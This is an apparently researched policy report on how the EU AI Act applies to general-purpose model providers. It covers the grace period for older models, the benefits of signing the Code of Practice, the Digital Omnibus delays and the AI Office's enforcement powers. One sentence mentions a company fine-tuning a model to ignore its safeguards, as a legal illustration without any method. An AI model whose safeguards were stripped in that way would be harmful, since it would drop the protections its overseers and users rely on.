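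A company that exceeds the one-third limit is in a worse position than the original provider. Clifford Chance noted that the guidelines avoid calling the result a new model, but concluded that the rules should apply to anyone who significantly changes an older model from 2 August 2025 onwards. If the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties for the modified model, not just document its own changes.

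The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the limit. Most modified versions of old open models therefore have no provider with a current duty. For example, if a company adds 20% to the compute of a 2024 model and sells the result in 2026, it is normally below the limit, and the original developer has until August 2027 to comply. Even then, the developer would document only its own model, not the company's changes.

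The one-third figure is only an indication, though. A company could in principle change a model's systemic risk with much less compute, for instance by training it to ignore its safeguards. The Commission could then treat the company as a provider, but it would have to prove the significant change without relying on that figure.

#### A model used internally and released later

A company that was still only experimenting with a model in July 2025 and released it that October had to comply at once. The guidelines offered such companies help but no extra time. They asked providers that expected difficulties to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply, and promised "particular consideration" to those that had never released a model with systemic risk before.

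The Commission considers that internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service for others. An online shop that used its own unreleased model to answer European customers in June 2025 could therefore claim the grace period, even if it did not sell the model itself until 2026.

A company's claim to the grace period is stronger if its model was already part of a product. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* describes a "rather hidden" legal fiction in recital 97, under which a company that builds its own model into a system and markets the system has also placed the model on the market. The claim is weaker for other internal uses, because Article 3 defines placing on the market as a first "supply" for distribution or use, and a company that uses its own model in the back office does not obviously supply it to anyone. The company would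 also need records showing that the relevant use began in time.

### How many models still qualify

Release dates give a first idea of which models still qualify in December 2026.

| Provider | Examples released before 2 August 2025 | A later generation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (May 2024), o3 (April 2025) | GPT-5 (7 August 2025) |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | Gemini 3 (November 2025) |
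| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 (May 2025) | Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) |

The models in the middle column keep the grace period until the deadline, as long as they stay on the market. But newer models soon replaced them as their makers' latest products. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the cut-off, and by early December 2025 all four companies had launched a newer generation. None of the flagship models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were selling in December 2026 came out before August 2025. Judging by release dates alone, the grace period now mostly covers models that customers have kept because of cost or habit, and open-weight models still in circulation.

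Counting by release date may understate how many models have until August 2027, because a later release can come from an earlier training run. Claude Opus 4.1 is a plausible example. Anthropic released it on 5 August 2025, three days after the cut-off, as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4. If both versions came from the same pre-training run, Opus 4.1 also has until August 2027. The same could be true of a model with an entirely new name, and only the provider and perhaps the AI Office would know.

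This uncertainty makes it hard to judge who is breaking the rules. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised OpenAI and Google for releasing GPT-5 and Gemini 3 with only brief descriptions of their training data, far less than the Commission's template requires. The criticism is right if each model came from a new pre-training run. If either was built from the same pre-training run as a model on the EU market before August 2025, its provider would not have to publish a training-data summary yet.

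The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that OpenAI had published a training summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol. The Lab could not tell why, but noted that OpenAI might not need a separate summary if Luna is the base model for Sol. Some of the 20 missing summaries may therefore be breaches, while others may not be required under the Commission's definition of a model.

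### Who gains most

The grace period saves a company less work than it seems to if the company also sells newer models. It already needs a copyright policy for those, and the guidelines allow one policy to cover all its models. It can also reuse some of its safety measures, including those for governing risk. The grace period mainly lets it postpone each older model's documentation, training summary, and model-specific testing and risk assessment.

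The rule gives providers a reason to keep an old base model in service, since further training on that base keeps the extra time while a new pre-training run loses it. This is unlikely to change what the leading developers do. In December 2026 less than eight months of the period remain, and a company that delayed a better base model for that long would risk losing customers to competitors. The incentive is more likely to matter when the choice is already close, for example when a smaller company is deciding whether one more round of fine-tuning would be enough.

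Companies that sell access to a model through their own servers gain more from the grace period than those that publish the weights. A company selling access can keep an old model on sale until July 2027 and then retire it, and would probably never have to document it. A developer that has published the weights cannot recall downloaded copies, so it would find it harder to argue in August 2027 that the model has left the market. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk also gain little, because they are exempt from most of the documentation requirements.

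The grace period most benefits a provider whose models all derive from pre-training runs that reached the EU market before August 2025, especially if those models pose systemic risk. On the Commission's reading, the provider can keep improving and renaming them until 2 August 2027 without meeting any of the duties in Chapter V. A frontier developer could hardly stay competitive that way for two years, but a company that mainly adapts its own older base model could.

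## What signing the Code of Practice changes for a provider

A company whose newest models already have to comply must also decide whether to sign the Code of Practice. According to the European Commission, thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which began in July 2024 and involved more than 1,400 participants. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the one on safety and security is for those whose models pose systemic risk. To sign, a provider emails the AI Office a single form, completed by someone with the authority to bind the company.

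People usually describe the benefit of signing as "lighter scrutiny", which covers several promises of different legal weight. Two are in the AI Act, so the Commission has to honour them. The others are Commission statements about how it intends to use its discretion, and one of those has expired.

| What a signatory gets | Source | Status since 2 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It can use the Code to show that it complies | Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the Act | In force until harmonised standards replace the Code |
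| The Commission considers its commitments when setting a fine | Article 101 of the Act | In force, and relevant for the first time |
| Supervision centres on whether it follows the Code, and the Commission trusts it more | Commission guidelines and FAQ | Continues, but the Commission can revise it |
| It can expect fewer requests for information and access than a non-signatory | Commission guidelines and FAQ | Continues, as an expectation only |
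| Incomplete early implementation counts as good faith | Commission Q&A | Ended |

### What the Act guarantees

Providers can rely on a code of practice to show that they meet the general duties (Article 53(4)) and the safety duties (Article 55(2)). If the AI Office asks whether a provider evaluated its model by state-of-the-art methods, a signatory can show that it did what the Code describes, while any other provider has to defend its own choice of methods.

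The signatory's answer is credible because the Commission and the AI Board have accepted the Code as adequate. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that the Commission's opinion of 1 August 2025 found the Code met the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. The Commission can still conclude that a signatory did not follow the Code, but it would struggle to argue that the Code's methods were wrong in general.

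The Code covers the Chapter V duties on copyright policy, safety and the two kinds of documentation. It does not cover the public summary of training content, which has a separate template, or the duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk. Signing the Code therefore does not help a provider that fails to publish a training summary.

The two articles also refer to providers that "adhere" to a code, and neither mentions signatures. A company that followed every measure without signing could argue that it had the same right to rely on the Code as a signatory. In practice, the Commission links the benefits to signing. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) promises "streamlined compliance" to "providers who sign".

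Article 101 does not specify how much a provider's commitments under the Code should reduce a fine. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) interprets the rule narrowly. It "may" treat commitments as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances, if the provider has implemented them. On that reading, a provider that signs the Code but does not implement it gets no reduction. Its broken commitments could even count against it, as evidence that it knew what to do and was negligent.

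### Why this is not a presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standardisation bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with one has a presumption of conformity, which means it is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers unless the authority proves otherwise. The Code does not create this presumption, so the Commission treats a signatory's adherence as one piece of evidence among others.

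In July 2026 the legislators confirmed, in Recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus, that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity" (Council of the EU, 2026, final text). The recital adds that providers should be able to rely on a code once it has been assessed as adequate. It cites Article 54(2) for this, apparently a mistake for Article 55(2), since Article 54 covers representatives in the EU.

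Some commentary blurs the difference between following the Code and having a presumption of conformity. An online encyclopedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, says that EU regulators "will assume" that providers following the Code meet the corresponding legal requirements. That is roughly a presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for harmonised standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* is more accurate in warning that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. However, adherence carries less weight than even a presumption, which is itself not conclusive because the authority can rebut it.

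The difference between following a harmonised standard and following the Code matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. A provider that had followed a harmonised standard would be safe, because the Commission would have failed to rebut the presumption that it complied. A provider that had followed the Code could not rely on that presumption, but it would still have some protection because the Commission must prove an infringement before imposing a fine.

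The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act and so give it "general validity" across the EU. The AI Act never explained what this would mean for companies that had not signed, but one possible reading was that the Code would become the only accepted way to show compliance. A company that prefers its own methods no longer has to worry that the Commission will make the Code compulsory by this route.

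### What the Commission has promised on its own account

The European Commission says in its guidelines that, for providers that adhere to the Code, it will "focus its enforcement activities on monitoring their adherence". It also says that these providers will benefit from "increased trust", because signatories will be open about the measures they take. These statements describe the Commission's priorities and don't limit its powers, so it can still demand documents from a signatory, test its model or fine it.

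The statements still have some legal force. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about a heating-pipe cartel, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not depart from its own published rules of practice in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. A signatory that was treated the same as a non-signatory could therefore ask for an explanation. A serious incident involving its model would probably be a sufficient reason. The Commission can also revise the guidelines, and has said it will review them in light of experience.

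Companies that do not sign the Code must report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these meet the Act's requirements. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing their measures with the Code's. It says they "may" receive more requests for information and model access throughout the model's life, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. This warning does not entitle signatories to a small number of requests.

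The European Commission's promise of good faith to signatories covered only the first year. In a Q&A last updated on 20 July 2026, the Commission said that during that year it would not treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they did not implement everything immediately, and would "not reproach them for violating the AI Act". It added that from 2 August 2026 it would use fines to enforce full compliance.

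In its FAQ on signing, the European Commission worded the promise more cautiously, writing that the AI Office "will not necessarily" consider such signatories to be in breach, and gave no end date. But it justified this leniency by the Code's recent publication, in July 2025, and the time needed for work such as the cybersecurity measures. A signatory could hardly rely on those reasons in December 2026, seventeen months after publication.

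Signatories' advantage over non-signatories was also smaller than it looked. On its help page, the European Commission acknowledged that some providers might need more time to implement the Code "or similarly adequate means", and promised to treat incomplete compliance as good faith without clearly restricting this to signatories. In its guidelines, the Commission made another concession, which covers all providers and has no end date. It plans to take into account that outside evaluators are still few and may use inconsistent methods.

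A company that signs now therefore gets no settling-in period. It can still rely on the Code, but it has to be following it.

### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that 26 companies were among the first to sign. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) reported 29 signatories in early February 2026. The total was also 29 in April, when the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 full signatories and xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter.

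By 1 August 2026 the European Commission's list had shrunk to 21 full signatories plus xAI, and the names were the same on 9 September. Eight little-known firms, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, had disappeared, and one, AI Studio Delta, had joined. The Commission gives no reason on the page. Signatories can withdraw at any time, but the Commission may also have removed firms that do not provide a general-purpose model.

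| Position in September 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 15 others, including Aleph Alpha, Cohere and IBM |
| Signed the safety and security chapter only | xAI |
| Not on the list | Meta and the Chinese developers |

The departures hardly affect the Code's coverage of the most advanced models, because every large developer on the April list stayed. The European Commission says that "most of the relevant providers" of these models have signed. Besides Meta, the main non-signatories are Chinese developers, which make many of the most capable open-weight models.

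#### xAI's partial signature

xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it can rely on the Code for its safety duties but has to show by other means that it meets its documentation and copyright duties. When announcing this decision in July 2025, xAI called the Code's copyright provisions an overreach.

The Act provides for a different kind of partial signature, in which a company whose models pose no systemic risk leaves out the safety chapter. The Commission has nevertheless accepted xAI's choice. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider loses the Code's benefits for any chapter it opts out of. In practice, a company can therefore refuse any of the three chapters it objects to and keep the benefits of the rest.

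#### Meta's refusal

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". According to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*, he cited legal uncertainties and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

In its Q&A on the Code, the European Commission maintains that the Code imposes no obligations and does not exceed the Act's scope. A company that disagrees with a measure can comply with the Act in another way.

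Both have a point. The Code contains requirements that the Act does not spell out, such as promoting a healthy risk culture, but no company has to accept them. Kaplan's complaint is stronger in practice than in law, because the Commission asks companies that reject the Code to measure themselves against it anyway. The Code also leaves some legal uncertainty, but this is a weaker reason for staying out, because a company that relies on its own methods faces more.

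Meta was still not on the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026. But *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026) reported on 1 August that Meta had accepted the separate EU code on marking AI-generated content. That code covers what AI systems show to the public, so it does not help Meta meet its duties as a model provider.

Meta released Muse Wonder in October 2026 and claims that it matches ChatGPT and Claude in coding and professional work. Meta's duties in Europe probably do not depend on whether it publishes the model's weights, although *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) argues that they do. The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and Meta's claim would make it hard to argue to the Commission that Muse Wonder is less capable than the most advanced models.

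On 30 November, Κωστάκη (2026) reported for the Cyprus News Agency, in *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν*, that Meta had told the Commission about the upcoming EU release of its Muse agent. Constantin wrote that Muse Wonder would power the agent's paid tier. If Meta offers that tier in the EU, it will have to show, without relying on the Code, that it has assessed and reduced the model's systemic risks. This could be the first major test of what the Commission accepts as "alternative adequate means".

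### The Signatory Taskforce

Signatories can also join the Signatory Taskforce, a forum that the Commission's original promises did not mention. The AI Office chairs the Taskforce, which dates from 2 February 2026 and aims to make sure that companies apply the Code coherently. Membership is optional, but most signatories have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. The Vademecum contains the Taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members.

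The Taskforce matters because much of the Code is open to interpretation. Members can find out how the AI Office interprets a vague measure before a dispute arises, and can argue for a reading that suits the way they work. Only the Commission can decide whether a company complies, but Taskforce members, which do not include Meta, have a chance to influence the standard it will apply to them.

Signatories also have a say in changes to the text. The Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years, which points to a first review by the summer of 2027. It will invite existing signatories to sign any new version, so the new text will not bind them automatically. If large-scale irreversible harm were imminent, the Commission would consider a rapid update, but signatories would also have to agree to that.

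### The case that signing is cheaper

The argument for signing is that the Code adds little work, because a company has to document its models and manage their risks whether it signs or not. Signing also means the company doesn't have to prove that its own methods are adequate or answer as many questions. It may reduce a fine, and the company can later withdraw.

This reasoning assumes that signing does not make the company easier to punish, that complying by other means costs more, and that the Commission may lawfully keep treating signatories and non-signatories differently.

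#### Written commitments as evidence

The Commission cannot fine a company for breaking the Code itself. Article 101 penalises infringements of the Act and failures to cooperate, and the Code is neither a law nor a contract with the Commission. The Commission describes signing slightly ambiguously. Its July 2025 invitation says that providers "signal their intent to adhere", which suggests a loose commitment, but the Commission wants the form signed by someone who can bind the company.

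Signing the Code makes a company easier to hold to account because the Code is more specific than the Act. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks. Commitment 8 of the Code requires signatories to allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must describe this allocation in their safety and security framework and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

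The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets Commitment 8 by its wording, context and purpose, much as a lawyer would a statute, and compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It then turns the measure on allocating responsibilities into a detailed checklist. An official could use the report to review a company's framework item by item, although it is not binding.

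If a signatory's framework puts a senior manager in charge of cyber risks and the post stays empty for six months, the vacancy is not an infringement in itself, because the Act does not require such a post. But the company has told the AI Office that this is how it manages the risk, so it must show that someone else did the work. If nobody did, the Commission has good evidence of both the breach and the negligence. If the company had never promised such a post, the Commission would first have to establish what adequate risk management required.

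Signatories add to this record when they advertise their compliance. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported on 31 July that OpenAI had publicly set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code. Customers and journalists can now compare that account with what the company does.

Withdrawing from the Code offers a provider only limited protection. A provider that withdrew during an investigation would lose the benefits of signing, anything it had already written could still be used as evidence, and its duties under the Act would not change.

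Signing therefore adds exposure, but staying out does not avoid it entirely. A non-signatory has the advantage of choosing what to promise, but it also has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are adequate, and the Commission can hold it to what it said.

#### The cost of complying by other means

How much work a company avoids by signing depends on how far its practices differ from the Code. If they are nearly the same, a company that doesn't sign can easily write a gap analysis, but it would also give up little by signing. If they are very different, a company that doesn't sign has to persuade the Commission that its methods work equally well, without an opinion like the one that declared the Code adequate.

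For a small company without systemic-risk models, signing is usually the easier choice. The transparency chapter includes a ready-made form for documenting a model, and the company does not need to sign the safety chapter. Signing saves less work for a provider of free and open-source models, which is exempt from most of the documentation.

For a large developer, the cost of a gap analysis is trivial. Uncertainty and the staff time needed to answer further questions are greater burdens, and both depend on how many questions the AI Office has the capacity to ask. A large developer may accept these burdens to avoid the Code's copyright commitment. The Act requires a policy for complying with copyright law, while the Code prescribes practices that the policy should include. A company that would have to change how it collects training data to follow those practices could save far more by not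 signing than it would spend on lawyers. It would still have to comply with copyright law, so it gains only where the Code is stricter or more specific than the law.

The second assumption therefore holds for most providers, but not for one that objects to a specific measure because it would be expensive to follow. Since the Commission accepts partial signatures, that provider can still sign the chapters that don't contain the measure.

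#### Equal treatment

EU law forbids the Commission from treating comparable cases differently without an objective reason. The Act provides part of that reason. It lets providers rely on a code, requires those that do not to show other adequate means of compliance, and makes commitments in a code relevant to fines. If two companies commit the same breach and only one has implemented the Code's commitments, the Commission can lawfully give that company a lower fine.

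The Commission can also defensibly ask non-signatories more questions, as long as it does so for the reason it gives, that it knows less about them. But its powers to request information and test for compliance depend on what it still needs to know, so a non-signatory that hands over a full gap analysis and complete documentation removes much of the justification for extra requests and tests. The separate power to test for systemic risks applies to signatories and non-signatories alike.

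The Commission could not send requests for information just to punish a company for refusing to sign, since that would make a voluntary code compulsory in practice. It also could not increase a fine because of the refusal. But a company would struggle to prove either motive, because the Commission can nearly always point to something it does not yet know about a new model.

Although the Commission trusts signatories, it could not dismiss a well-founded complaint about a signatory's model just because the provider had signed the Code.

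## What the Digital Omnibus postponed and what it did not

A company deciding how to comply with the AI Act also has to judge whether the law will change. That was in doubt between mid-2025 and mid-2026 because companies and politicians were asking the EU to pause the Act, and the EU did postpone part of it.

### The calls for a pause

The campaign to pause the Act peaked just before the duties for model providers began in August 2025. In June, CCIA Europe asked EU leaders for a pause, and Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called the rules confusing and also wanted one. On 3 July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and the French model developer Mistral AI, published an open letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop". It would cover both the duties for general-purpose models, then a month away, and the rules for high-risk systems, due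 in August 2026.

On 4 July the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, ruled out any pause and described both dates as legal deadlines. The duties for models began on time four weeks later.

In September 2025 Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness has shaped much of EU policy, proposed a narrower pause that would cover only the high-risk rules and last until their drawbacks were better understood. He did not ask to pause the rules for general-purpose models, and said that the Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines had clarified companies' responsibilities.

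### From proposal to law

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules after all, but not the duties for general-purpose AI models. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the proposal was part of a wider package that also covered data protection, cookies and data sharing, and the Commission expected the package to save businesses €5 billion by 2029.

The Commission wanted a flexible delay. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the high-risk rules would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other support were ready. They would have started by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, depending on the type of system.

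Parliament and the Council both preferred fixed dates. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects February 2026 comments from 21 member states. There, Germany objected that a flexible timetable would prolong uncertainty, and Denmark, Estonia and Ireland also wanted fixed dates.

Austria suggested applying the high-risk duties on time and delaying only the penalties. Authorities could have given guidance or asked for corrections in the meantime. The Act had treated model providers in much the same way in their first year, when they faced no fines. The legislators instead postponed the high-risk duties themselves.

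The law took effect only just in time:

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days before 2 August |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reach a political agreement | 87 |
| 16 June | Parliament adopts its position | 47 |
| 29 June | The Council gives its final approval | 34 |
| 8 July | Parliament and the Council sign the regulation | 25 |
| 24 July | The Official Journal publishes it | 9 |
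| 27 July | It enters into force | 6 |

Finland had warned in its comments that additions to the bill would push its adoption closer to August, even though companies needed to know well in advance which rules would apply. If adoption had taken a week longer, the high-risk rules would have begun to apply as originally planned. Companies that had stopped preparing for them would then have been in breach, at least until the new law took effect.

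### Which dates moved

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets the new dates.

| Rules | Original date | Current date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in sensitive areas such as employment, education and migration (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk systems linked to regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
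| Marking of AI-made content by systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | None |
| The Commission's powers to investigate and fine model providers | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Duties for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 | None |

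Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, gives the first delay as seventeen months, but the dates are sixteen months apart.

The short delay for marking was a compromise. The Commission and the Council wanted to give existing systems until February 2027, while Parliament wanted to give them until November 2026. Several governments opposed any extra time. Poland called the issue a "red line", arguing that unmarked AI content could do serious harm in the current geopolitical and electoral climate. The extra four months ended on 2 December 2026, so the marking duty now applies to older systems too.

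The legislators did not change the articles that matter most to a model provider's timetable: Articles 53 and 55 on duties, Articles 91 to 93 on the Commission's powers, Article 101 on fines, and Article 111(3) on older models. They rewrote parts of Article 113, which sets the Act's start dates, but not the part that covers models. On 2 August 2026, Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the model rules had become enforceable, as planned.

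A few smaller amendments do affect model providers. The law changes how the Commission approves codes of practice, and it lets providers use sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct certain harmful biases in a model. It also clarifies their duties to customers who build high-risk systems. Article 25 already required a supplier and its customer to agree in writing on the information and technical access the customer needs to comply. The amended version expressly mentions suppliers of AI models, and a new clause in Article 99 allows fines for breaches. These duties start with the high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest.

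### Why the rules for models kept their dates

The legislators gave two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that would help companies comply were late, and governments were late in appointing the national authorities that would supervise those companies. Neither reason applies well to general-purpose models, because providers already had the Code of Practice and the Commission enforces the rules itself, so it did not have to wait for 27 governments to appoint authorities.

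The duties for models, unlike the postponed ones, had begun to apply more than three months before the Commission made its proposal. Delaying them would have suspended rules that companies already had to follow, including companies that had just signed a code to show that they would comply.

The model rules survived the campaign of summer 2025, when business leaders asked for both the model rules and the high-risk rules to be paused. But there is little sign that the model rules came under the same pressure as the high-risk rules once the bill was under negotiation. In the member states' comments on Article 113, no government asked for a later date for models. The Netherlands proposed amending Article 101, but only to add fines for AI systems, and its draft kept the 3% maximum for model providers. The outcome shows that the EU had no strong reason to delay the model rules in 2026. It is weaker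 evidence of what the EU would do if a large group of governments demanded a delay.

### What the law added

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more power over AI systems. Under the original Act, the Office could supervise a system if the same provider had developed both the system and the general-purpose model it was based on. The amended Article 75 makes the Office the only supervisor of most such systems and extends this to cases where two companies in the same group made the model and the system. It also gives the Office sole responsibility for AI systems that are, or are part of, very large online platforms and search engines.

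National authorities still supervise systems linked to regulated products, systems for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. (Biometric systems are in a different point of Annex III from critical infrastructure, although Cuatrecasas describes the critical infrastructure exception as covering them.) The Office also usually has no authority over businesses that only use someone else's system.

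Articles 75a to 75d set out what the AI Office can do about these systems:

- It can demand information, and order a company to give access to a system, explain it and keep relevant data.
- It can inspect business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Where national law requires a court's permission, the Office must apply for it.
- It can make a company's commitments binding and close the case, for any breach of the rules on systems.
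- It can impose fines under Article 99. The maximum is 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, 3% for most other breaches and 1% for misleading answers, with fixed amounts as alternatives.
- It can impose daily payments until a company complies.

The Office must publish its decisions on breaches and commitments, including the names of the companies and any penalties. It can also recover the cost of its work from a company that has broken the rules.

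For now, these powers can be used to enforce only a few rules, mainly the transparency rules and the list of prohibited practices, because most of the duties for high-risk systems have not started. The Omnibus extended that list, with effect from 2 December 2026, to systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose and systems where such output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce because the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. A developer whose own image generator has weak safeguards could therefore face the 7% maximum fine.

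### How the daily payments add up

Article 75c caps the payment for each day at 5% of a company's "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" in the previous financial year. The sensible reading is that both income and turnover are daily averages, because a literal reading might allow a payment of 5% of annual turnover every day, which would be disproportionate.

On that reading, a company with annual turnover *T* pays at most 0.05 × *T*/365 per day. The total reaches 3% of annual turnover when:

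0.05 × *T*/365 × days = 0.03 × *T*

days = 0.03 × 365/0.05 = 219

If a company refuses to comply for more than 219 days, the daily penalty payments can exceed the maximum fine of 3% of turnover. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the limit is about €13.7 million per day, or €3 billion after 219 days. At that rate, the payments would pass the 1% maximum for misleading answers after 73 days and the 7% maximum for prohibited practices after 511 days.

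These are upper limits, and any payment must be proportionate. Spain asked why there should be a limit, since Article 99 sets none for companies under national supervision. Even with a limit, daily payments discourage stalling, which a single fine at the end of a case does not.

### Why these powers do not apply to models

The new powers apply to AI systems. For models, the Commission still has to rely on Articles 91 to 93 and on the fines in Article 101. Suppose a company sells a chatbot based on its own model. If the company refuses a formal order from the AI Office to explain how the chatbot marks AI-made text, the Office can impose daily payments. If it refuses to hand over the model's technical documentation, the Commission can fine it but probably cannot impose daily payments.

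Press coverage sometimes blurs this distinction. In October, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reported on draft rules under which six kinds of investigative step would each restart the limitation period. Its summary describes the affected companies as "platform and model operators", but the procedural rules for models had been in force since August, and the draft appears to be the separate set of rules that Article 75c requires for systems. Similarly, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) uses "inspect" in its headline for what the Act calls an evaluation, which does not include searching a provider's offices.

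The two sets of powers may not stay entirely separate in practice, because the AI Office supervises both the models and most of the large developers' products. Under Article 75a, the AI Office may use information from its work on systems "only for the purpose of this Regulation", which means the whole AI Act, including the rules for models. If officials inspecting a chatbot company found evidence that it had never assessed its model's risks, they could probably use that evidence to open a case about the model.

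This has limits. The Office has to tell the company what an inspection is about, and the company could challenge a search that was really aimed at its model. Inspections cover only premises in the EU, and many leading developers keep most of their technical staff and records elsewhere. A company that offers a model but no product of its own is hardly affected.

### What providers could learn from the delay

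Waiting to comply can save a company money. In July 2025 the Commission said that neither deadline would move, but less than five months later it proposed to move one of them. A company that believed the Commission and prepared its high-risk systems for August 2026 spent the money sixteen months early. Doing nothing would have saved that money, but the company could not have been sure the deadline would move until the last week of July 2026.

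The postponement may permanently exempt some systems from the high-risk rules. Under Article 111(2), the rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the rules start. By moving the start date, the Omnibus gave companies longer to release systems that qualify for this exemption. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in mid-2027 may never have to meet the high-risk requirements if its design doesn't change significantly. However, if the tool is intended for use by public authorities, it must comply by August 2030. Spain complained that the exemption leaves such systems without effective oversight and proposed the 2030 deadline for all of them, but the final text does not include this.

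More delays may also follow. Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems, argues that the changes were largely cosmetic and that the EU only gained time. If so, the same complaints are likely to return before December 2027. In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, Stan (2026) reported in July that industry found the EU's deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far.

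Model providers have much less reason to draw this lesson. Their own request for a pause failed, and a provider that ignored its duties in August 2025 in the hope of a delay has been exposed to fines since August 2026. They also have no equivalent of the exemption for older high-risk systems, because the grace period for older models ends on a fixed date whether or not the model changes.

Companies had complained about both sets of rules, but the EU postponed the ones for which its own standards and authorities were not ready. This suggests that a provider should pay more attention to whether the EU has finished its own preparations than to how strongly the industry objects. For general-purpose models, the guidelines, the Code and the enforcement procedure are all in place. The AI Office may lack the staff to use its powers fully, but that is a reason to expect slow enforcement, not a change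 in the law.

On balance, the Digital Omnibus gives companies with high-risk systems a fairly good reason to expect further delays, but gives model providers a weak one. Providers with many older models have a stronger reason, because August 2027 is the only important date for models still ahead, and legislators find it easier to move a deadline that has not yet passed.

### Whether the EU could still reopen the model rules

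As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a proposal to change the duties for models or the August 2027 date, but the Commission has not promised to leave the rules alone. Its 4 November announcement, *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*, says that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, plans to continue a "deep cleaning" of EU digital law. It does not single out the rules for models.

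Other recent signals point towards keeping them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen told a conference in the autumn that the EU would keep enforcing its rules, and that she praised the Act as a strong basis for dealing with AI agents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge EU leaders to fully enforce the rules for the most advanced models.

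Time is also running out to change the 2027 date. The Omnibus took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, even though legislators were rushing to meet a deadline. At that pace, a proposal made on 5 December 2026 would take effect on 12 August 2027, ten days too late. The EU can move faster when a bill only changes dates, as in 2025, when it postponed some of its sustainability reporting rules in less than two months. A late postponement for older models is therefore possible, but no proposal exists yet, and one would need broad support in both Parliament and the Council.

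The Commission can change some of the rules without a new law, unless Parliament or the Council objects. It can adjust the compute threshold for systemic risk, the criteria for placing a model in that class, and the required contents of the technical documentation. Raising the threshold could exempt some providers from the safety duties. The Commission cannot use these powers to move the August 2027 deadline.

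## How the AI Office has used its powers, and what limits it

The European Commission, which prefers dialogue, wrote on its help page that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", because the AI Office would continue its technical compliance dialogues and, if anything, intensify them.
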